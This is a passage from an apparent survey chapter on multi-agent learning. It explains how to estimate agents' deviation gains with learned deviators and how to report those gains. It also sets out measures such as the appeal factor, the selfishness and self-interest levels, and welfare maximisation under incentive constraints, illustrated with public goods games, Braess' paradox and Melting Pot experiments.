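The estimate is therefore a lower bound, apart from sampling error. In the public goods game with four contributors, a deviator that still contributes 20% of the time earns 2.4, which gives an estimate of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Random exploration left on after training also lowers the estimate, so Dewey and colleagues switched it off when they measured their deviators' results.

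The bound can be very loose. Timbers and colleagues trained deviators against two versions of AlphaZero in Go, and these won about 20% of their games against one version and 40% against the other. A copy of the frozen agent would win half its games if the two took turns to move first, so neither deviator had found any gain. The researchers then trained deviators against a weakened AlphaZero that searched only one continuation per move, and raised that number in stages to 800. These deviators won around 90% of their games. AlphaZero was as exploitable as before, so the higher win rate came from a better search for deviations.

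Restricting a search can increase the gain it finds. Earlier researchers used local best response against Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program. Their deviators won 522 or 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand, depending on which bets they could make. When forced to check or call through the first two betting rounds, the deviators won 4,020 and 3,763. Having fewer options can't improve the result of a perfect search, so the first two figures were far below Slumbot's true exploitability. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 against a reconstruction of Slumbot, more than the local searches won without the restriction but only about a third of what they won with it.

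Weak searches can also distort comparisons between agents. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) estimated how exploitable several agents were in Diplomacy, a multiplayer board game. Against one simple kind of deviator, some agents trained by reinforcement learning looked less exploitable than an agent trained to imitate recorded games. Against the strongest deviators available for each agent, the ranking was less clear, possibly because the researchers had a worse value function for attacking the imitator.

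The most direct way to test a learned deviator is to use it where the exact answer is known. Naboulsi did this in a small auction, mixing equilibrium play with random play in different proportions to create policies of known exploitability. He trained five deviators against each mixture. The average estimate was 0.903 for an exact value of 0.900, 0.039 for 0.043, and 0.011 for 0.020. He concluded that the method was reliable down to about 0.04 in that game.

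The limit rose to about 0.10 when each bidder received three signals instead of one. In that game, a true value of 0.05 gave an estimate of 0.028. Naboulsi then applied the method to an auction with eight signals and about 600 trillion possible histories, far too many for an exact calculation. The deviators gained 0.999 against random bidding and 0.071 against a naive bidder, but nothing against two trained policies. Naboulsi interprets the zero gain as an exploitability below about 0.04. This assumes that accuracy gets only slightly worse between three signals and eight, which he acknowledges is an extrapolation.

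His other checks are easier to repeat. He doubled the deviator's training and enlarged its network, and the estimates for the random and naive bidders stayed the same. Dewey and colleagues also tried a network with layers four times as large and found no better deviation. Such checks can rule out some causes of a weak search, but a larger network trained in the same way may miss the same deviations. A deviator's success against an easy opponent is also weak evidence that it would find a subtle flaw in a strong one.

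The deviator's progress during training is also informative. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared a policy that always folds with a rough approximation of an equilibrium. The two policies had almost equal exact exploitabilities, at 1 and 1.01, but the deviator had more difficulty exploiting the approximation. Two agents with the same deviation gain may therefore differ in how easily a learning agent would discover that gain.

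### Sampling noise and the best of many candidates

A measured gain is the difference between two averages, and both contain random error. Suppose each of the four players contributes with probability 0.9. The best deviation is never to contribute, and its true gain is 0.45. The measured gain has a standard error of about 0.10 with 16 games for each policy and about 0.01 with 1,600, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games.

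Reporting only the best of several noisy estimates biases the result upward, although noise alone does not. Suppose a researcher trains 20 deviators, all of which learn never to contribute, tests each on 16 games and reports the best result. By chance, some deviators will play games in which the other agents contribute unusually often. The best of the 20 will show a gain of about 0.56 on average, although no policy can have a true gain above 0.45. The same bias arises when a researcher saves a deviator at many points during training and reports the highest score.

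Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the deviator on one set of episodes and measuring its gain on another. Luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the second estimate equals the chosen policy's true gain on average. Dewey and colleagues reduced the bias differently, by averaging a deviator's last ten evaluations instead of choosing the best one. Averaging over independently trained deviators also avoids the bias, but failed searches lower the estimate. Since every deviator gives a lower bound, the best one is the most informative once the researcher has tested it on new episodes.

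Choosing which frozen agent to report causes the opposite bias. A researcher who trains many agents and reports the one with the lowest measured gain tends to understate how exploitable the training method's agents are. To deal with this, Rudolph and colleagues first tried 50 settings for each algorithm and game, with three random seeds per setting. They then trained new agents with the five best settings and ten fresh seeds, and reported the results from both stages separately.

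A smaller upward bias comes from replacing negative estimates with zero. The replacement is reasonable, since a true gain can't be negative, but it removes only downward errors. If the true gain is zero and the standard error is 0.1, the reported value will average about 0.04. With four such agents, NashConv will average about 0.16 even though none of them has an incentive to deviate. Researchers can avoid this bias by publishing the original estimate with its interval.

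### What the deviator can see and remember

The other agents' policies may depend on information that agent $i$ never observes, such as their private cards or memories, so freezing those policies leaves a partially observable single-agent problem. The deviator should have access to all information available to agent $i$, including its past observations and actions, and to nothing else.

Giving the deviator too much information makes the estimated gain too high. In matching pennies, a player has no profitable deviation if the opponent shows heads half the time. A deviator that could see the opponent's coin before choosing would win every round, for an apparent gain of 1. This mistake is easy to make because a simulator contains the full state of the game. Naboulsi uses the same code in all his games to determine what each bidder can see, because leaking an opponent's private signal would invalidate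 the results without causing a visible error.

ISMCTS-BR uses the opponent's policy in its search, but the deviator doesn't see the opponent's actual cards. Knowing the policy helps the search find a best response faster but doesn't change how much reward a best response can get. Timbers and colleagues note that if researchers can only observe an opponent's actions, they can train a second network to imitate the opponent and use that network in the search. A poor imitation weakens the deviator, but the measured gain is still a lower bound on the true gain as long as the final test uses the real opponent.

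Giving the deviator too little memory makes the estimated gain too low, as in the earlier tit-for-tat example. In the public goods game where the players forgive one defection, a deviator with no record of earlier rounds can't plan to defect just once, because it doesn't know whether it already has. If it defects in every round, its return falls from 20 to 12.85. If it defects with the same small probability in every round, it gains less than 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the best response.

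A network that remembers past rounds can find the better plan, but the search is harder. In Naboulsi's auctions, the number of information states grows exponentially with the number of signals, and a bidder with eight signals has 1.68 million information states. A larger class of deviations can therefore increase the true gain while making the estimate less accurate.

### Testing a fixed list of deviations

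Researchers can also choose the deviations in advance. In *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, they list policies for each player, simulate combinations of them and record the average returns in a table, which they can then analyze with ordinary game theory. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the method to work from around 2000, including studies of pricing and bidding games with up to 20 agents and three hand-written strategies. Researchers later used the method to explain why a 2003 tournament of trading programs was prone to ruinous price cutting.

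The method suits settings that are easy to simulate but hard to describe with equations. It makes results easier to reproduce, since other researchers can test the same policies. With ten policies for each of four players, the full table has 10,000 entries, or 715 if the players are interchangeable. Finding the gains at a single joint policy takes only 37 entries, one for the joint policy and nine for each player's alternatives.

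Statistical theory can bound the error in the estimated gains for the listed policies. If every return in the table is within 0.05 of its true value, every gain is within 0.1, because a gain is the difference between two returns. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) describes similar guarantees that, when each player uses a single listed policy, an approximate equilibrium of the table is also an approximate equilibrium of the simulated game. These guarantees cover only the policies that the researchers allowed.

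An estimate that leaves out one policy can miss almost the entire gain. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2021) gives an example with two players and three strategies. If both players use the first strategy, each gets 0. A player gains 0.1 by switching to the second strategy and 3 by switching to the third. Testing only the first two strategies would therefore give an estimated gain of 0.1 instead of 3.

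Adding learned policies to the list reduces this problem. The *policy-space response oracles* method, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, repeatedly trains a new response to the policies on the list and adds it. But Wang and colleagues found that even a list combining the policies from several such runs could make a joint policy look stable when players could gain a lot by deviating from it in the full game. A final search outside the list can find some of the missing deviations.

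### What a reported gain should state

Readers need the following information to interpret an estimated gain:

- The deviation class, which covers the actions the deviator could take, what it could observe and remember, and any fixed list of policies.
- The training budget, including the search method, the number of steps and any test against a known exact value.
- The seeds, meaning how many deviators the researchers trained, how they chose among them, and which version of each frozen agent they used. In one of Naboulsi's tests, the final policies had an average exploitability of 0.052, while averaging the policies from the second half of the same training runs gave 0.021.
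- An interval from fresh episodes, along with the variation between training runs. An interval from episodes alone reflects luck during testing, but not the chance that another training run would find a better deviation.
- The reward scale, including the range of possible returns, the discount factor and whether the figure is the largest gain, the sum or the average.

In a full report on the four players who each contribute 90% of the time, researchers might write that they trained five deviators without memory for 10,000 one-round games each and chose the best by testing them on separate games. They might add that, over 1,600 new games for each policy, the chosen deviator gained 0.44 units per game (95% interval 0.42 to 0.46), where payoffs range from 0.5 to 2.5 units.

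## When a gain shows a conflict with collective welfare

Even an accurate deviation gain measures only one agent's own return. Hao and colleagues use it to measure misalignment, but a good measure of misalignment would be large where individual and collective interests conflict and small where they agree. The public goods game shows that the gain doesn't follow this pattern.

Suppose each of the four players contributes with probability $p$. Each player's gain is $0.5p$, and expected welfare is $4 + 4p$.

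| Probability of contributing | Each player's gain | NashConv | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |

If four selfish learners started from full cooperation and gradually stopped contributing, their deviation gains would fall to zero while welfare halved. The payoff function would stay the same, so individual and collective interests would still conflict. The gains would be zero because every player would already be free riding.

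### Zero gains at bad outcomes

The same thing can happen on a road network. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* (Tumer and Wolpert, 1999) describes six drivers who travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, where each driver's delay is 10 times the number of drivers on it, and a wide stretch, where the delay is 50 plus that number. With three drivers on each route, each driver's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83.

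A new link then lets drivers use both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones. The link's cost to each driver is 10 plus the number of drivers using it. At the new equilibrium, two drivers take each old route and two take the shortcut, and everybody's total cost is 92. No driver could lower their cost by switching routes alone, either before the link opened or at the new equilibrium, so all the gains are zero in both cases, even though all six drivers are worse off with the link.

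Agents with no conflicting interests can also have zero gains at a bad outcome, as in the earlier common-payoff game. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) gives a simpler example. Two players each get 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, welfare is zero, and both gains are also zero because neither player can do better by switching alone.

### Positive gains without a conflict

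In a common-payoff game, a positive gain means only that the team hasn't finished learning. In the earlier example, two agents each get 10 if both pick 0, 4 if both pick 2, and nothing if one picks 0 and the other picks 2. When their choices differ in this way, the agent that picked 2 could gain 10 by switching to 0, and its partner could gain 4 by switching to 2. NashConv is therefore 14, but either switch alone would help both agents equally. In any common-payoff game with $n$ agents, a deviation that gains one agent 1 unit raises welfare by $n$ units.

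A deviation can also move reward from one agent to another without changing the total. In the earlier matching pennies example, the player who switches to always showing heads gains the 0.4 that the opponent loses, so welfare stays at zero.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to report what the deviation does to welfare beside what it does for the deviator:

$$W(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) - W(\pi)$$

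| Starting point | One agent's deviation | Change for the deviator | Change for the others | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four players contribute | Keep the unit | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Nobody contributes | Contribute | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Six drivers split evenly, new link open | Take the link | +2 | −28 | −26 |
| Two teammates pick 0 and 2 | Switch from 2 to 0 | +10 | +10 | +20 |
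| Opponent shows heads 70% of the time | Always show heads | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Free riding and taking the new link both benefit the deviator and reduce welfare, so the positive gain in those rows shows a conflict. When nobody contributes, there is still a conflict, because a helpful action lowers the helper's own payoff by 0.5. A deviation gain doesn't include that loss because it counts only changes that benefit the deviator.

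To find out whether cooperation would last, researchers therefore have to measure the gain at a cooperative joint policy, ideally the one with the highest welfare. If they don't know which one that is, they can use the best one they have found and report its welfare. A low gain at the policies the agents learned may only mean that cooperation has already collapsed.

### The appeal factor

An agent may have several profitable deviations, and the most profitable one needn't be the most harmful. Apt and Schäfer compare deviations by dividing the deviator's gain by the welfare that the deviation destroys. For a deviation $\pi'_i$ from a welfare-maximising joint policy $\pi$, the *appeal factor* is

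$$\frac{J_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi)}{W(\pi) - W(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i})}$$

A deviation's appeal factor is the agent's gain divided by the resulting loss in group welfare. When all four players contribute, a player who switches to free riding gains 0.5 and reduces group welfare by 1, so the appeal factor is 0.5. A driver who takes the new road link gains 2 and reduces group welfare by 26, so the appeal factor is about 0.08. The higher the appeal factor, the harder it is to discourage the deviation by giving the agent a stake in the group's success.

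Apt and Schäfer make this idea precise by adding a fraction $\alpha$ of social welfare to every player's payoff. The *selfishness level* is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some welfare-maximising outcome becomes a Nash equilibrium. In the public goods game, a player who contributes along with the other three then gets $2 + 8\alpha$, while a lone free rider gets $2.5 + 7\alpha$. These payoffs are equal at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the selfishness level is 0.5, the same as the appeal factor.

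Their characterisation theorem explains why the two numbers agree. Adding $\alpha W$ to each of $n$ payoffs multiplies total welfare by $1 + \alpha n$, so the best outcomes for the group stay the same. A best outcome $\pi$ is an equilibrium of the modified game if, for every deviation,

$$\alpha \left[ W(\pi) - W(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) \right] \geq J_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi)$$

The left side is how much of the bonus the deviator loses, and the right side is its gain. An unprofitable deviation satisfies the inequality for any $\alpha$, since the left side can't be negative. If a deviation is profitable and reduces welfare, dividing by the welfare loss shows that $\alpha$ must be at least the appeal factor. But if a profitable deviation leads to another outcome with maximum welfare, the left side is zero and no bonus is large enough.

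Apt and Schäfer call a best outcome *stable* if no player can profit by moving alone to another best outcome. For a stable outcome to become an equilibrium, $\alpha$ must be at least as large as the highest appeal factor among its profitable deviations. Since only one best outcome has to become an equilibrium, the selfishness level is the smallest such $\alpha$ across all stable outcomes. If no stable outcome exists, the level is infinite.

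Matching pennies has an infinite level for this reason. The payoffs in every outcome total zero, so every outcome is a best one, and in each the losing player would rather switch. This result holds only if policies must always choose the same action. If players may randomise, the level drops to zero, because when both show heads at random half the time, neither can gain by deviating.

### How the selfishness level changes with the game

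The values of the formulas for two well-known social dilemmas move in opposite directions as the group grows. In Apt and Schäfer's $n$-player prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator loses $c$ and gives a benefit $b$ to every other player. In a public goods game with multiplier $m$ between 1 and $n$, everyone shares the multiplied contributions equally.

$$\text{prisoner's dilemma: } \frac{c}{b(n-1) - c} \qquad\qquad \text{public goods: } \frac{1 - m/n}{m - 1}$$

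| Players | Prisoner's dilemma, cost 1 and benefit 2 | Public goods, multiplier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.98 |

In the larger prisoner's dilemma, a defector saves the same amount but denies a benefit to more people, so defecting destroys more welfare. In the public goods game, a free rider always destroys 1 unit of welfare, but a contributor gets back less of its own unit as the group grows, so free riding gains the player more. A larger group can therefore make the dilemma milder or more severe, depending on whether each additional member receives a new benefit or a share of an existing one.

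In the public goods game, a higher multiplier lowers the selfishness level. With four players, the level is 1.25 when the multiplier is 1.5 and 0.125 when it is 3. Apt and Schäfer note that experiments with people have found more free riding in larger groups and less when the multiplier is higher.

The level can also be infinite in a game where every deviation gain is modest. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much of the same product to make, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms each earn $12 - t$ per unit after costs, where $t$ is their total output. They can reach their highest joint profit, 36, by making 3 units each. If one firm then makes more, it gains at the other's expense.

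| Output of the deviating firm | Its gain | Joint profit lost | Appeal factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 29 |
| 3.01 | 0.0299 | 0.0001 | 299 |

The best response is to make 4.5 units, so the deviation gain is 2.25. But smaller increases have much higher appeal factors. Joint profit barely changes near its maximum, so the loss shrinks with the square of the extra output, while the firm's gain shrinks in proportion to the extra output. The appeal factor therefore grows without limit as the increase gets smaller, and Apt and Schäfer show that this happens at every joint optimum. Their tragedy-of-the-commons model of a shared resource has an infinite level for much the same reason.

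Although the level is infinite in this example, a moderate bonus brings joint profit close to its maximum of 36. Joint profit at the firms' equilibrium is 32 without a bonus. Giving each firm a bonus of $\alpha$ times joint profit raises the equilibrium figure to about 35.3 with $\alpha = 1$ and 35.98 with $\alpha = 10$. The level is infinite because the definition requires exactly 36, which no finite bonus reaches. Apt and Schäfer suggest studying how the best equilibrium's welfare varies with $\alpha$, which is more useful than the threshold for a designer who can accept a slightly imperfect outcome. Welfare here also includes only the firms' profit, and their customers would prefer the lower prices that come from higher output.

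### The prices of anarchy and stability

Economists and computer scientists are more familiar with two other ratios that compare individual and collective interests. The *price of anarchy* is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead. In the public goods game, the highest possible welfare is 8 and the only equilibrium has a welfare of 4, so both ratios are 8/4 = 2.

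These prices measure how much welfare the group loses at an equilibrium, whereas the selfishness level measures how large a stake in the group would be needed to prevent the loss. The two measures can give very different results. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus a bonus for the player who named it and minus an equal penalty for the other.

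In the traveler's dilemma with a bonus of 2, a player who names 99 against 100 earns 101 instead of 100 and reduces the total from 200 to 198. This deviation has an appeal factor of 1/2, and no other deviation from the best outcome is profitable, so the selfishness level is 0.5, as in the four-player public goods game. But each player has a reason to undercut the other at every number above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Welfare falls from 200 to 4, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 50, compared with 2 in the public goods game. Apt and Schäfer prove that a game can combine any positive selfishness level with any price of stability above 1.

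Adding a constant to every payoff also affects the measures differently. Paying every player in the public goods game an extra 10 units regardless of what they do changes nobody's incentives. The selfishness level stays at 0.5, but both prices fall from 2 to 48/44, or about 1.09. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor changes the deviation gain but none of these three measures.

Rescaling only one player's payoffs can change whether a deviation counts as harmful to the group. If one contributor's payoffs were 10 times as large, it would gain 5 by free riding while the others lost 1.5 in total, and the formula would count free riding as an improvement in welfare. Any measure that uses the sum of returns treats a unit of reward as worth the same to the group whoever receives it. Researchers who rescale each agent's rewards separately to make training more stable have to undo the rescaling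 before they add up the returns.

### Using a tolerance instead

Apt and Schäfer also consider a measure much closer to the deviation gain. Their *stability level* is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which some outcome that is best for the group is a $(1+\varepsilon)$-approximate equilibrium, meaning that no player can multiply its payoff by more than $1 + \varepsilon$ by switching strategies alone. In the public goods game, a free rider gets 2.5 instead of 2, so the stability level is 0.25.

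This amounts to measuring the gain at a welfare optimum and dividing it by the player's present payoff. It avoids measuring at a bad equilibrium, but it ignores how much the deviation hurts other players. It also changes when a constant is added to every payoff. With the extra 10 units for everyone, free riding raises a player's payoff from 12 to 12.5, and the stability level drops from 0.25 to about 0.04.

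The two levels are equal in some games, such as those in which players share the cost of the facilities they use and each player chooses a single facility. Suppose two players share a facility that costs 6, so each pays 3, and one of them could use a facility that costs 1 instead. Moving would save that player 2 and raise the total cost from 6 to 7, which makes the selfishness level 2. It would also cut the player's cost to a third, which requires an $\varepsilon$ of 2. Apt and Schäfer show that the stability level is never above the selfishness level in cost-sharing games or the public goods game, but they leave the general relationship open.

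### How much self-interest agents can keep

The selfishness level describes a bonus but not who would pay for it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask instead how much of their existing rewards the players would have to share. Under *reward exchange*, each of $n$ players keeps a proportion $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

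$$r'_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The *self-interest level* is the largest $s$, the share of their own rewards that players keep, at which cooperation is individually best. In the public goods game, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5, of which the player bears $0.5s$. It also raises the other three players' payoffs by 1.5 in total. The contributor receives a third of what those players give away, which is a gain of $0.5(1-s)$. The loss and the gain are equal at $s = 0.5$, so players prefer to contribute if they keep less than half of their own rewards and to free ride if they keep more.

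The self-interest level and the selfishness level are both 0.5 here, but only by coincidence. A more severe dilemma has a higher selfishness level and a lower self-interest level. With ten players and the same multiplier, for example, the selfishness level rises to 0.8 and the self-interest level falls to 0.2. The self-interest level can't fall below $1/n$, because at that point every player receives an equal share of the total and wants whatever is best for the group.

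In these games, one level can be converted into the other. If a designer adds $\alpha W$ to each payoff and then scales all payoffs down to keep the total the same, each player keeps $(1+\alpha)/(1+\alpha n)$ of its own reward. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and four players, this fraction is 1.5/3, or one half.

The conversion fails where the two definitions require different things. Apt and Schäfer's definition requires the best outcome to be an equilibrium, possibly one of several, while Willis and colleagues' requires cooperation to be best whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, for example, suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, that hunter gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is zero. But a hunter whose partner hunts hares also does better hunting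 hares, so both could get stuck hunting hares. Making the stag the better choice whatever the partner does requires a self-interest level of 2/3.

Sharing equally with everyone can also make players give away more than necessary. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which each cooperator gives up 1 so that the next player around a circle receives 3. With equal sharing, all three must give away two fifths of their rewards. If each player shares only with the player whose choices affect it, a quarter is enough.

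### Estimating the level by training agents

The arithmetic above needs a short list of actions with known payoffs. For larger games, Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level in 2025 by training agents and observing when they began to cooperate. They used three environments from the Melting Pot suite, with these incentives:

- Commons Harvest, the apple-picking game for seven agents described earlier.
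- Clean Up, in which seven agents pick apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning the river takes time that an agent could spend picking apples.
- Externality Mushrooms, in which five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red one gives the eater 1, a green one gives all five agents equal shares of 2, and a blue one gives the other four equal shares of 3. Orange ones destroy red mushrooms. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

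The researchers started with agents trained only on their own rewards, then introduced reward exchange and lowered $s$ in stages, continuing each time from the policies the agents had already learned. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, and they ran the whole procedure with five random seeds. They chose a selfish starting point to make the test hard. If agents abandoned selfish behaviour at some value of $s$, cooperation was probably attractive from almost any starting point.

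To decide when the agents were fully cooperating, Willis and colleagues found the value of $s$ with the highest average total reward and compared the other values with it. They used a one-sided Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group, and treated a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1. Their estimate was the largest $s$ that wasn't worse than the best by this test.

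| Environment | Estimated self-interest level | Average total reward at the lower end | Average total reward at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 540 | 295 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | 4,613 | 4,173 |
| Externality Mushrooms | None, because it isn't a social dilemma | – | – |

In Commons Harvest, the agents had to give away about 70% of their rewards before all five runs recovered. In Clean Up, reward exchange changed how the group divided the work. Before the exchange, three agents in a recorded run cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full time and picked no apples, and its only reward was its share of what the others picked.

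The Clean Up estimate is less certain than the one for Commons Harvest. At $s = 0.29$ the p-value was 0.06, so the researchers rejected that value under their threshold of 0.1. Under the more common threshold of 0.05 they would have kept it, and the two environments would have had the same estimated level. Using only five seeds also pushes the estimate upwards, because a small sample makes it harder to show that a result is worse.

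### What training outcomes reveal about incentives

Reward exchange didn't raise welfare in Externality Mushrooms, even though the game looked like a social dilemma, since a red mushroom gives its eater more than a green one does. To find out why, Willis and colleagues took one cooperative policy and one selfish policy from their training runs and tested every possible mix of the two among the five agents. Agents were generally better off with the cooperative policy, because an agent that eats green mushrooms causes more of them to grow and later benefits when the others eat them.

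Agents trained from the start in the five-player game ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little. They could have increased their own rewards by switching to the cooperative policy, but training didn't produce that policy because its benefits arrived many steps later. These agents had positive deviation gains and low welfare without the conflict that defines a social dilemma. Someone who saw only the poor result might have blamed the agents' incentives and introduced payments to fix them.

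The same comparison confirmed that the other two environments are dilemmas. In Commons Harvest, an agent did better with the selfish policy however many of the others cooperated, while total reward rose with each additional cooperator. The comparison is direct evidence about incentives, but it covers only two policies. The selfish policy may not be the best response to six cooperators, so the true deviation gain could be higher than the difference in the agent's reward between the two policies.

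The training results are harder to interpret because they depend on both the agents' incentives and what the agents can learn. Even at their most cooperative, the seven agents in Commons Harvest collected less in total than a single agent did alone. When they shared all rewards equally, each would have earned more if six had stood in a corner while one harvested. "Full cooperation" in these experiments therefore means the best result this algorithm achieved, not the best possible result.

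The starting point also affected the outcome. In a separate test, agents that had only played alone also learned to cooperate when trained together at a value of $s$ slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. The estimated level is better understood as the amount of sharing at which this algorithm can train selfish agents to cooperate than as a fixed property of the game. Freezing the cooperative agents and training a new deviator against them would test the narrower question of whether any agent could gain by ceasing to cooperate, though a weak search could miss a profitable deviation.

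### Measuring alignment separately from behaviour

Another approach is to define alignment so that behaviour can't affect it. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study games in which people delegate their decisions to AI agents, which then interact with each other. Things can go wrong because an agent's goals differ from its user's or from other agents' goals, or because the agents pursue their goals badly, alone or together. The researchers define alignment by the payoffs and capability by how well the agents play.

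Their measure of an individual agent's capability is closely related to the deviation gain. It places the agent's payoff on a scale from 0, the worst it could get against the others' present policies, to 1, the best it could get. In the public goods game, the best and worst payoffs differ by 0.5, and a player that contributes with probability $p$ falls short of the best by $0.5p$, so its capability is $1 - p$. Hao and colleagues would treat this shortfall as misalignment, but here it counts as a lack of individual skill.

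This sounds odd for four players who all contribute, since each has an individual capability of 0. Sourbut and colleagues measure the group's success separately, as collective capability, which reflects how much welfare the agents achieve beyond what their individual play would guarantee. The four contributors score 1, the maximum. Their willingness to contribute therefore counts as a mistake when each player is judged alone, but as an achievement when they are judged as a group.

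*Collective alignment* compares the agents' preferences across every outcome of the game, including those that never happen. It puts each agent's payoffs on a common scale and measures how far they are from the group's welfare. The result is 1 if all agents have the same preferences and 0 in a zero-sum game. In the public goods game, it is about 0.13 when the 16 combinations of choices have equal weight and the distance is Euclidean. This value is the same whether everybody contributes or nobody does.

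High collective alignment doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Sourbut and colleagues construct a series of two-player games in which alignment gets arbitrarily close to 1, yet the players lose almost all the available welfare at the only equilibrium. The players agree on nearly every comparison between outcomes, but their few disagreements are enough to lead them to a bad one. A deviation gain at the best outcome would show that a player wants to leave it, which an average over all outcomes can hide.

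Tumer and Wolpert proposed a stricter condition in their work on routing traffic through computer networks. A system is *factored* if any change in one agent's behaviour raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the collective objective. They point out that a system can fail this condition even when the collective objective is the sum of the individual rewards. In the public goods game, for example, free riding raises one player's payoff but lowers the sum.

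Giving every agent the collective objective as its reward makes a system factored, but in a large group an agent can hardly tell how its own actions affect the total. Tumer and Wolpert therefore subtract from that reward what the total would be if the agent's actions were set to zero and everything else stayed the same. In the public goods game, the resulting reward is 1 for contributing and 0 for keeping the unit, whatever the others do. In their simulations, network costs were up to 32% higher when routers minimised the cost of their own traffic than when they used rewards based on this idea.

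In a factored system, a positive deviation gain always means that the agent could benefit both itself and the group by changing its behaviour. When all the gains are zero, no agent can raise the collective objective alone, which is why *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes the Nash equilibria of such systems as local maxima of that objective. A local maximum can still be poor. Apt and Schäfer's coordination game is factored, and when both players choose B, their gains are zero and they get nothing unless both switch to A.

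## Maximising welfare under incentive constraints

Agents can have zero deviation gains at a poor outcome and large gains at a good one, so a designer has to consider gains and welfare together. One way is to maximise welfare while limiting every agent's gain:

$$\max_{\pi} \; W(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta_i(\pi) \leq \varepsilon \;\text{ for every agent } i$$

Each condition $\Delta_i(\pi) \leq \varepsilon$ is an *incentive constraint*. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the solution is the Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare. A larger $\varepsilon$ also allows joint policies from which some agents would gain by deviating.

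In a single round of the public goods game, each player's deviation gain is half its probability of contributing, so the constraint caps welfare at the $4 + 8\varepsilon$ found earlier, for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5. If the designer requires zero gains, no player contributes.

### Policies, rules and rewards

That result assumes the designer can choose only the players' policies. A designer who can also change the rules has better options. Suppose each free rider pays a fine of 0.5, which the other three players share. A lone free rider then gets 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, the same as it would get by contributing. Every player's deviation gain at full contribution is therefore zero, and welfare is 8.

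| What the designer can choose | Tolerance ε | Best behaviour within the constraint | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 0 | Nobody contributes | 4 |
| Policies | 0.1 | Each player contributes 20% of the time | 4.8 |
| Policies | 0.5 | Everybody contributes | 8 |
| Policies and a fine of 0.5 | 0 | Everybody contributes | 8 |

With a fine of exactly 0.5, players are indifferent between contributing and free riding, so every other joint policy also satisfies the constraint. A slightly larger fine would make contributing strictly better.

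The incentive constraint must include transfers in each agent's reward. Hao and colleagues maximise expected welfare over a "reward or transfer mechanism", on the condition that no agent could increase its expected reward $R_i$ by deviating. But they define $R_i$ as the agent's individual reward function, before any transfer. Taken literally, this means that the gain from free riding in the constraint is still 0.5, however large the fine is. Earlier in the same survey, they write the condition correctly for mixed-motive systems, with each agent maximising its reward plus its transfer $t_i$.

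The earlier formula also requires *budget balance*, meaning that expected transfers add up to zero. Without it, a designer who counted transfers as part of welfare could appear to improve any system by paying every agent a million units. Fines paid to the other players cancel out in the total, so they change incentives without inflating welfare.

### Whether cooperation has to be an equilibrium

A company that operates every robot in a warehouse has little reason to impose incentive constraints. It can train the robots to maximise their total reward, and no robot will switch policies for its own benefit, because the company decides which policies run. The constraints could only lower welfare, and would halve it in the public goods game without fines.

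If all the agents share one reward, the incentive constraint does not lower the maximum achievable welfare, because the best joint policy is already an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that the remaining difficulty is coordination.

Many methods for mixed-motive problems raise welfare by letting agents share rewards, private information or network parameters. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) argue that blending the agents' interests this way makes the setting more cooperative, but not the agents themselves. They call the pursuit of welfare regardless of incentives *unconditional cooperation*. In *conditional cooperation*, the agents must also be in equilibrium.

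They argue that unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit, as when a lone free rider exploits three contributors in the public goods game. They also argue that designers often can't choose the interests that matter. Engineers can program the rewards of a self-driving car, but not those of the people who use it. Similarly, an auctioneer can't just give an item away to whoever claims to value it most, because bidders would have an incentive to exaggerate.

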